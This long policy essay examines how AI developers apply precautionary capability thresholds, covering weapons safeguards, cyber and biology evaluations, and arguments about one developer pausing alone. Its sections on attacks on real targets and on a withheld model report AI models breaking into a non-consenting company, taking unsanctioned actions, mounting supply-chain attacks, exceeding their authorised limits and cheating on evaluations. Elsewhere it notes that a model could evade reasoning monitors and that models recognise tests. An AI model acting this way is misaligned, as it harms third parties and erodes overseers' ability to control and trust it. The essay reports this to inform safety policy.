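Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic could not place Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, safely below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model knew more about these subjects than its predecessors, but the company had not established that it had reached the threshold. In the opening of the announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic said that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible in the way it had been for every earlier model. The company did determine that Opus 4 didn't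 need an even higher level of protection and that another new model, Claude Sonnet 4, didn't need the stronger protections, so the standard didn't automatically restrict every new release.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3, which include classifiers that block only a narrow class of material about weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the classifiers are meant to stop long sequences of help with making a weapon, not to hide single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. To protect the model's weights from theft, it adopted more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice.

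Anthropic had begun preparing these protections before it had a model that needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic also described the decision as provisional, saying it might remove or adjust the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee also said he couldn't be sure that it could, but that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT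 agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

OpenAI's account of its tests shows why it was unsure. The results set only a lower limit on what the system could do, because users might get more out of it with better prompts, further training or more time. But the system could also look up answers online, which could raise its score on questions meant to test its reasoning, so a higher score might not have resolved that uncertainty.

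OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the system to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and sent suspicious ones to experts for review. The company's list of safeguards, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, also includes always-on classifiers and a clear process for enforcing its rules. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think the same year, after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

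*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without waiting for definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical review, objected that OpenAI's security standard was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it. If the safeguards are weak, the restriction prevents less harm than the developer assumes, so there is less reason to accept its drawbacks.

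In October 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons as "limited and contested". But both companies had released their models, with added filters and security that placed little burden on most users. Under the decision rule, a small chance of danger is enough to justify restrictions that light. The 2025 cases are therefore good examples of precaution, but they don't show that the same evidence would have justified keeping the models from the public.

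### A limit for dangers nobody has named

Anthropic and OpenAI knew which danger they were worried about, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits before they know what the dangers are. He made the proposal in his OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and the company made a broader call for shared thresholds at the end of the month.

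Developers first train a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. Log-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts on average. To calculate it, testers give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

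where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. Lower is better. A model that was certain of every correct token would score 0, and one that gave each of them a 50% chance would score about 0.69.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's own code. The percentages below show the probability that a model with each score would give each correct token if it gave them all the same probability. They assume that the scores use natural logarithms, as the formula does.

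| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What OpenAI says appeared at that level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction have come with seemingly disproportionate gains in ability. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models get better at recognising tests. He thinks AI could begin making major discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027,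 which would leave less time to respond.

He therefore wants developers to agree not to exceed a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no report of another developer agreeing.

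The proposal is about the most extreme form of the argument for anticipation, because it gives no estimate of L and describes no particular harm. It relies on a pattern in past models, and Pachocki matched abilities to scores only after the abilities had appeared. Even if the pattern is real, new abilities need not be dangerous. The case for a limit depends on some of them being dangerous and on developers discovering which ones too late.

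Comparing error per token across companies' models is difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, their errors per token are 1.00 and 0.75. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit would stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that this was not a specific proposal and that the scores would be easy to adjust. Dividing the total error by the number of characters, for instance, would remove the difference in the example.

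The choice of text is harder to fix. Companies train on different mixtures of data, so a score on OpenAI's private code partly reflects how much a model has learned about code like OpenAI's. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, since some of what people write is impossible to predict. Near that limit, a tiny improvement might represent a large gain in ability.

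The most serious problem is that perplexity misses capabilities that models gain after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. During that period OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it decided it couldn't treat as safe in biology. A limit based on perplexity alone would have given little warning of this.

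Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses, and his reference to "other measurements" allows for tests that capture the effects of later training. With those tests added, perplexity could still be useful as an early signal that a model needs closer examination, but it is much less convincing as the threshold at which development must stop.

### Objections to acting early

A restriction imposed because nobody can rule out a danger may last until someone can. The month after it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary rating, still without definitive evidence, according to its *GPT-5* system card. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, it said that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Models are improving faster than the tests. If this continues,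 developers will restrict more and more models because tests can't rule out danger, and people will learn little from the restrictions about which models are dangerous.

Developers should say in advance what would end a restriction. In the illustrative example, the developer could promise to lift it if the model passed a test that catches 85% of dangerous models instead of 80%, because a clean result would then bring the chance of danger to just under 1%. It could also set an expiry date, after which it would have to justify the restriction again with new evidence. Anthropic said it might remove Opus 4's protections but did not specify in its announcement what result would be enough. Pachocki's proposal is better in principle because it makes continuing conditional on a better way to monitor models.

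Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, such a limit could become an indefinite halt. Supporters of precaution might accept indefinite limits on a few questions, but it is much harder to accept indefinitely withholding a model that could be useful to millions of people. Uncertainty doesn't always last, though. OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and less than a month later it concluded that the model had it.

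Another objection concerns who bears the burden of restrictions. If the prior belief of 5% is right, a developer that restricts every such model will restrict nineteen safe ones for each dangerous one. Restriction is still justified under the decision rule because the dangerous model would do so much harm. But the rule is based on the sum of everyone's gains and losses, and users of the nineteen safe models are burdened by protection they didn't need. Anthropic admits that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions. Biologists are especially likely to notice, because much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon is also useful for medicine.

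Supporters of restriction can reply that a careless release also harms people who had no say in it. The victims of a biological attack may never have used the model, and the developer would probably not bear most of the loss. That is a reason to give some weight to their safety, but not to impose a broad restriction where a narrow one would do. Developers could publish how many legitimate requests their filters block so that outsiders could estimate C.

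Critics also suspect, as they did with GPT-2, that developers raise alarms because it suits them. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that, based on the company's modelling, someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, a remark quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The company's formal position was much less striking: it had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold. A reader who saw only Kaplan's remark would have thought the product was very powerful.

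Shared limits raise the same suspicion, because a company may propose a limit that its rivals would reach first. Manheim's point about tokens shows how this could happen even by accident. On the other hand, OpenAI gave its competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing the scores, and Mowshowitz thanks the company for accepting a real disadvantage.

Suspicion of a company's motives doesn't favour either side of the dispute. A company can gain by exaggerating a danger, but it can also gain by demanding more proof of one, as Casper and colleagues say the tobacco industry did. It also has a commercial reason to play down risks, because it wants to release its products. Outside testers who can examine the model and the developer's data can judge a claim of danger much better than anyone guessing at the company's motives.

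## What capability tests have shown about danger

Developers and outside testers have now run many of the tests central to this dispute, and the results differ by domain. Models have found unknown flaws in real software and broken into real organisations, which shows that they can carry out cyberattacks, but a cyber catastrophe remains a forecast. In biology, models beat most experts at answering questions about laboratory work but gave novices little measurable help in an actual laboratory. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes mostly from the companies doing that research.

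### A practice network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. On the way it must map the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The institute gives the model standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

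Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first made available only to selected users, was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was also the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

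Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so the newer Mythos may be much better than GPT-5.5 or no better. But even one complete attack shows that a model can do all the steps in sequence without a person guiding it.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to them. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate scores. But results were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens.

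AISI also uses a larger set of short, self-contained tasks to estimate the longest task, measured by the time an expert would take, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Once a model passes every task, the test can no longer show how capable the model is, so a developer can't use the test to rule out a higher level of danger.

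### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI's decision on Astra is the clearest case so far of a developer acting on its highest threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring all work in which Astra acted as an agent. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

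On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training with rewards for good results) on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. It had never before paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

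The threshold was probably not the main reason for the two-week halt. OpenAI said in its September account that it paused the training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, to harden the systems on which it trains models, although it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also stopped some research work immediately after the break-in, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. The threshold's effect is clearer in the safeguards OpenAI added after August 7, such as monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

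OpenAI did not stop developing Astra either. According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. Some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks waited for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws during training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, remembered a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then tested it on 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the tests it found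 and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI also gave the model to Irregular, a company that tests how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. The table compares Astra with its predecessor on four of the tests reported in OpenAI and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current software and devices that contain no planted flaws | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
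| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out a long attack in several stages | 59% average success | 27% average success |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out what a program does without its source code | 99.2% within four tries | 68.7% within four tries |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit software inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The most relevant test used real, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a browser and some standard research tools, then let it work with up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protections, though on a build that lacked some of the public version's defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws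 in the core of a hardened operating system and use one to gain greater privileges.

Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that let an attacker run commands on a database server, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. It broke into a browser's JavaScript software, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack.

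Part of the difference may come from the test conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access, many agents and more than a day, whereas Irregular kept it off the public internet. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Outsiders can't compare their targets because OpenAI has withheld the product names while the products' makers fix the flaws.

A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical by building attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the company has described only two such targets in any detail. The browser test fits the alternative definition better, because Astra devised a new attack from a broad goal. OpenAI therefore has strong evidence that Astra can defeat some hardened software, but its claim that Astra can do so across many systems is partly an inference.

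The decision supports the case for restricting models early, because OpenAI's precaution was brief and its fear about the model's ability proved largely right. But these tests measured what Astra could do without human help, not how much it would help criminals who already had other models or whether defenders would fix the flaws first. They therefore don't establish how much risk a release would add.

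### What the public could not use

OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 with most of its offensive cyber abilities blocked. Anyone who wants to use more of them for defence must apply for Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted users. At launch, a small group of testers got first access to Astra for advanced security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

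OpenAI's figures show how much this withholds. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an attack proving that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For requests to test an organisation's defences by attacking them, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests. A security team without special access can still use Astra to review code, but will usually have to prove in some other way that a flaw matters.

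The release also depends on the safeguards working. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak requests, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds classifiers and account checks to catch what the model lets through. It also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions, partly by reading the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in that reasoning and could evade such monitors when told to, so this safeguard has become less reliable.

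### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

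Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and were told what to achieve but not how. They also had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant could complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

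Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with individual tasks. With models, 68.8% of people grew cells, compared with 55.3% without, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

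The trial is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. For the three core tasks together, the combined analysis estimated an uplift factor of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, about 9% would succeed with one, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

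The trial is evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, such as making novices five times as likely to succeed, but it is only weak evidence for or against a 50% improvement. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, so the result bears on Anthropic's decision to protect it in 2025. Anthropic had been unable to rule out the danger, and Hong and colleagues neither showed it nor ruled it out.

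Their observations help explain why good test scores did not lead to more success in the lab. The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hands-on skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the group with models found them less helpful by the end of the trial than in the second week.

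The trial provided a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and simplified some of the tasks. But a real attacker might have more time or training, or a better model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it.

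### Biology since the trial

Other researchers have measured uplift with computer-based tasks, which is quicker and cheaper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Such tests can show whether novices can get expert knowledge out of a model, but the laboratory trial shows why that doesn't prove they could make a weapon.

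OpenAI's tests of Astra have the same limitation. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, Astra scored 55.8%, while human experts averaged 22.1%. Astra passed the warning level on three of four tests for the High threshold after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. However, OpenAI thinks two of those tests may now be too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change this classification.

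For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model could help design something new. In one, the model had to predict how well certain coronaviruses enter cells. Astra scored below the passing mark on all four, which is some evidence that it had not reached the threshold. But OpenAI said the passing marks for the three newest tests were preliminary and had been difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If those marks are too high, a model could become dangerous while still failing every test.

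Anthropic calls its thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. It first added protections for CB-1 with Opus 4, as a precaution. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because CB-2 requires a model to replace the scarce specialists such a team would need, and a model can make specialists faster without replacing them. But nobody has published a trial with skilled teams that shows when a model goes from speeding up specialists to replacing them.

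The biological danger is still partly a prediction. Models have enough biological knowledge to worry experts. Researchers have measured modest benefits from using them on some laboratory tasks, but have not shown that a model lets a novice do what the threshold describes.

### Measuring faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of its pace. To judge whether that has happened, the company has to measure its own progress, decide what a normal pace would have been and estimate how much of the difference is due to AI. It has far better information on all three than anyone outside the company.

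The choice of normal pace matters a great deal. If effective computing power normally grows B-fold in a year and this year grew G-fold, the pace has changed by a factor of

ln(G) / ln(B).

Suppose growth this year was 40-fold. If a normal year is ninefold, as in Anthropic's own example, the pace is about 1.7 times normal, which is below the threshold. If a normal year is only sixfold, the pace is about 2.1 times normal, which crosses it. Anthropic would have to choose between these baselines using its own records and separate the effect of AI from that of new staff or extra chips.

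Tests of single tasks are easier to check but don't measure the overall pace. OpenAI gave Astra 41 bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra fixed 78% of them. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI still concluded that Astra was below its High level for AI self-improvement, partly because success with a small model doesn't show that an AI could design and run a much larger training project.

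Even a large improvement at some tasks may not double the pace of research. Suppose coding and debugging take half the time in a project and AI makes them ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.8 times, because people still do the other half at the old pace. Research could accelerate quickly later, since automating part of the remaining work would push the speed-up well past two.

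The link to harm is also less direct than in the other domains. Faster research is not itself a catastrophe, and much of it would be useful, but the fear is that models will become dangerous faster than people can test and secure them. This danger is mostly anticipated, and the people best placed to confirm or refute it work for the companies that would have to slow down.

### Attacks on real targets

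During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had not agreed to take part. The break-in reduces the doubt about whether models can succeed outside practice networks, but it doesn't show that customers could have done the same with a released product, because OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI says later tests suggest that those safeguards would have prevented the attack, though outsiders have only the company's word for this.

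Other developers had similar failures. Axios reported that Anthropic found its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. AISI also had an incident, with 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its count. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI knew of no resulting harm.

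These incidents showed that models can do damage before release, which most thresholds were not designed to prevent. They provide less evidence about misuse, because no criminal was involved. Anthropic reported the clearest case of misuse earlier, in November 2025. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code product against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them.

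Tests at the time would not have made such a model look especially dangerous. By AISI's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, could reliably complete only cyber tasks that take an expert up to 16 minutes. But the spies were directing the model, so it did not have to carry out the whole operation alone. Tests of what a model can do alone can miss the harm that skilled people do with its help. Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, so the campaign could not have triggered one.

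None of these events came close to the "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework, and Anthropic's report rests on the company's own investigation. Still, people who want to wait for demonstrated danger now have examples of both unauthorised attacks and deliberate misuse. No one has yet shown how much damage would follow if more people had these abilities, or how much of it better defences would prevent.

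### A model withheld for its behaviour

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. By this account, OpenAI shelved the model because it acted without permission, not because of how capable it was.

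A developer's options depend on whether the danger comes from a model's disobedience or its abilities. Training can make a model more obedient without making it less able, so OpenAI could in principle correct GPT-6.1 Astra and release it. A dangerous ability is harder to remove, so a developer usually has to restrict who can use the model. A disobedient model is also much more dangerous if it can break into hardened systems.

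OpenAI had demonstrated the behaviour in its own tests, but it only expected the harm it wanted to prevent and had not yet observed it. Its framework sets no level of disobedience at which a release must stop, so the company had to rely on its own judgement, and outsiders can't tell whether it applied a consistent standard.

Tests of the original GPT-6 Astra show how hard it would be to set such a threshold. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a simulation to see whether a model given a very hard cyber task would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for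 GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

Both results may be accurate, because a model can learn to behave well in one kind of situation and still misbehave in another. Models that recognise a test may also act differently during it, which makes every kind of evaluation less reliable. A behavioural threshold would need to cover many unfamiliar situations, preferably ones that outsiders designed and the developer did not use in training.

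### Measurements that would settle more

The most useful next test of cyberattack ability is an attack on a network that somebody is defending. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. It should also run more attempts. If a model succeeded in 15 of 50, the 95% interval would be about 18% to 45%, much narrower than for 3 of 10. To settle the disagreement over Astra, an outside tester could repeat OpenAI's experiment with the same time and number of agents on a list of hardened systems chosen beforehand. OpenAI would first have to say how many successes would count as "many".

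Those tests would still not show how much harm the models add. Researchers could compare how quickly attackers exploit newly discovered flaws with how quickly hospitals, schools and small companies fix them. If these defenders are keeping up as models improve, Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is stronger, but if they are falling behind, there is more reason to limit access while they catch up.

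Researchers need a larger biology trial with current models. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. The 2025 groups were less than a third of that size. A trial could need fewer people if participants had longer to finish, since more of them would succeed. For novel weapons, researchers would have to study trained biologists working on safe design problems, because a trial with novices can't show whether a model replaces a specialist.

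A company could randomly assign similar AI research projects to teams using its newest model or an older one, then let outside auditors compare the results. It would have to define its measure of progress and its normal pace before the experiment began. The projects using the older model would go somewhat slower, but the company would learn how much of its progress came from the newer model.

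## The case against restraint by one developer alone

Even a developer with proof that its model is dangerous can argue that holding it back alone would do little good. Other companies are building similar models, and some may be less careful. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused would be less able to study how to make AI safe.

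Anthropic's reasoning combines two arguments, and opponents of unilateral restraint often add two more: that an authoritarian state might take the lead, and that defenders need a dangerous capability before attackers have it. These arguments rest on different premises, and one that justifies continuing to train a better model may not justify releasing a model or relaxing the safeguards on one the company already sells.

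### Others will release it anyway

The most common argument is that withholding a capability prevents little harm because people will soon get it elsewhere. This holds only if another developer soon offers a model about as good at the dangerous task, people who want to misuse that model can get past its safeguards, and releasing the capability would do little harm before then.

If all of that is true, the developer has a case for releasing its model, or relaxing its safeguards on that one capability. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to the near future.

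The argument is much weaker as a reason to train a more capable model. A leading company that trains its next model creates a capability nobody else has yet. It can say that a rival would soon have done the same, but the rival can say this too. If two companies each go ahead only because they expect the other to, both predictions come true, even though both might have preferred to wait.

Holden Karnofsky, who popularised if-then commitments and later led Anthropic's rewrite, doesn't think this describes the industry. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right about even one capable company, the prediction isn't circular, because that company would go ahead whatever the others did. But he did not name the companies, so his claim is hard to check.

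### Losing a place at the frontier

A careful developer may also fear that it would lose its influence if it paused. It needs access to the most capable models to study their dangers, and governments and rivals may listen less to a company that has fallen behind. Karnofsky adds that a company proposing a mutual slowdown is more credible if it is winning.

This argument supports continuing to train models, but not releasing their dangerous functions. The company needs revenue, but it can sell a model with those functions restricted, as OpenAI did when it sold Astra with most of its offensive cyber abilities blocked. The argument is also a poor reason to relax safeguards. If the world benefits from having this company at the frontier because it is more careful than its rivals, that benefit shrinks as the company becomes less careful.

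How much a company would lose depends on the length of the pause. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. A company can probably absorb a delay of weeks, but a pause of several years could leave it with little influence and only outdated models to study.

Some evidence suggests that a leading company can influence others. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But Anthropic had this influence partly because it made a public commitment, and rivals may follow its example again when it weakens that commitment.

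The argument also depends on the developer being more careful than whoever would replace it. Any company can believe this about itself, and outsiders have good reason to ask what the developer has done with its influence so far.

### An authoritarian state in the lead

Some people worry less about a careless company than about an authoritarian government that gains military or political power from AI. They assume that developers in that country are close enough to overtake the leading developer if it paused. This argument supports continued training, and perhaps giving the leading developer's own government early access. It does not support a public release, which the authoritarian government could also use, and it is a strong reason not to publish the weights.

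The argument also assumes that the foreign state can't steal the leading model. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels for AI models, and GovAI explains that Level 4 would protect a model's weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic now recommends roughly this level for the whole industry once models reach its thresholds for more dangerous capabilities, but doesn't promise to reach it alone. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have models that needed such protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

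If he is right, a state with good hackers might obtain each new model soon after the company trains it. Continuing to train would then make both sides more capable without preserving much of a lead. The leader might still have more computing power to run its models, so theft would not erase its whole advantage. But a company that cites foreign competition as its reason for moving fast should spend heavily on security, even if this slows it down.

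### Giving defenders a head start

The last argument is that defenders need early access to a dangerous capability to prepare for it. This works only if the capability helps defenders as well as attackers, and if defenders can act on what they learn before attackers catch up. Where a developer can identify trustworthy defenders, the argument supports releasing the model only to them. OpenAI counts such restricted access as a safeguard, reasoning that the recipients won't use the model to cause severe harm.

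The case for a wider release is stronger when vetting is slow or leaves out people who need help. Hospitals and small companies, for example, may not know that a programme for defenders exists.

The argument applies much better to cyberattacks than to biological weapons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" if models helped novices make biological weapons. For cyber operations, it thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary because people could use the same abilities for defence. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer.

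### Who "they" are

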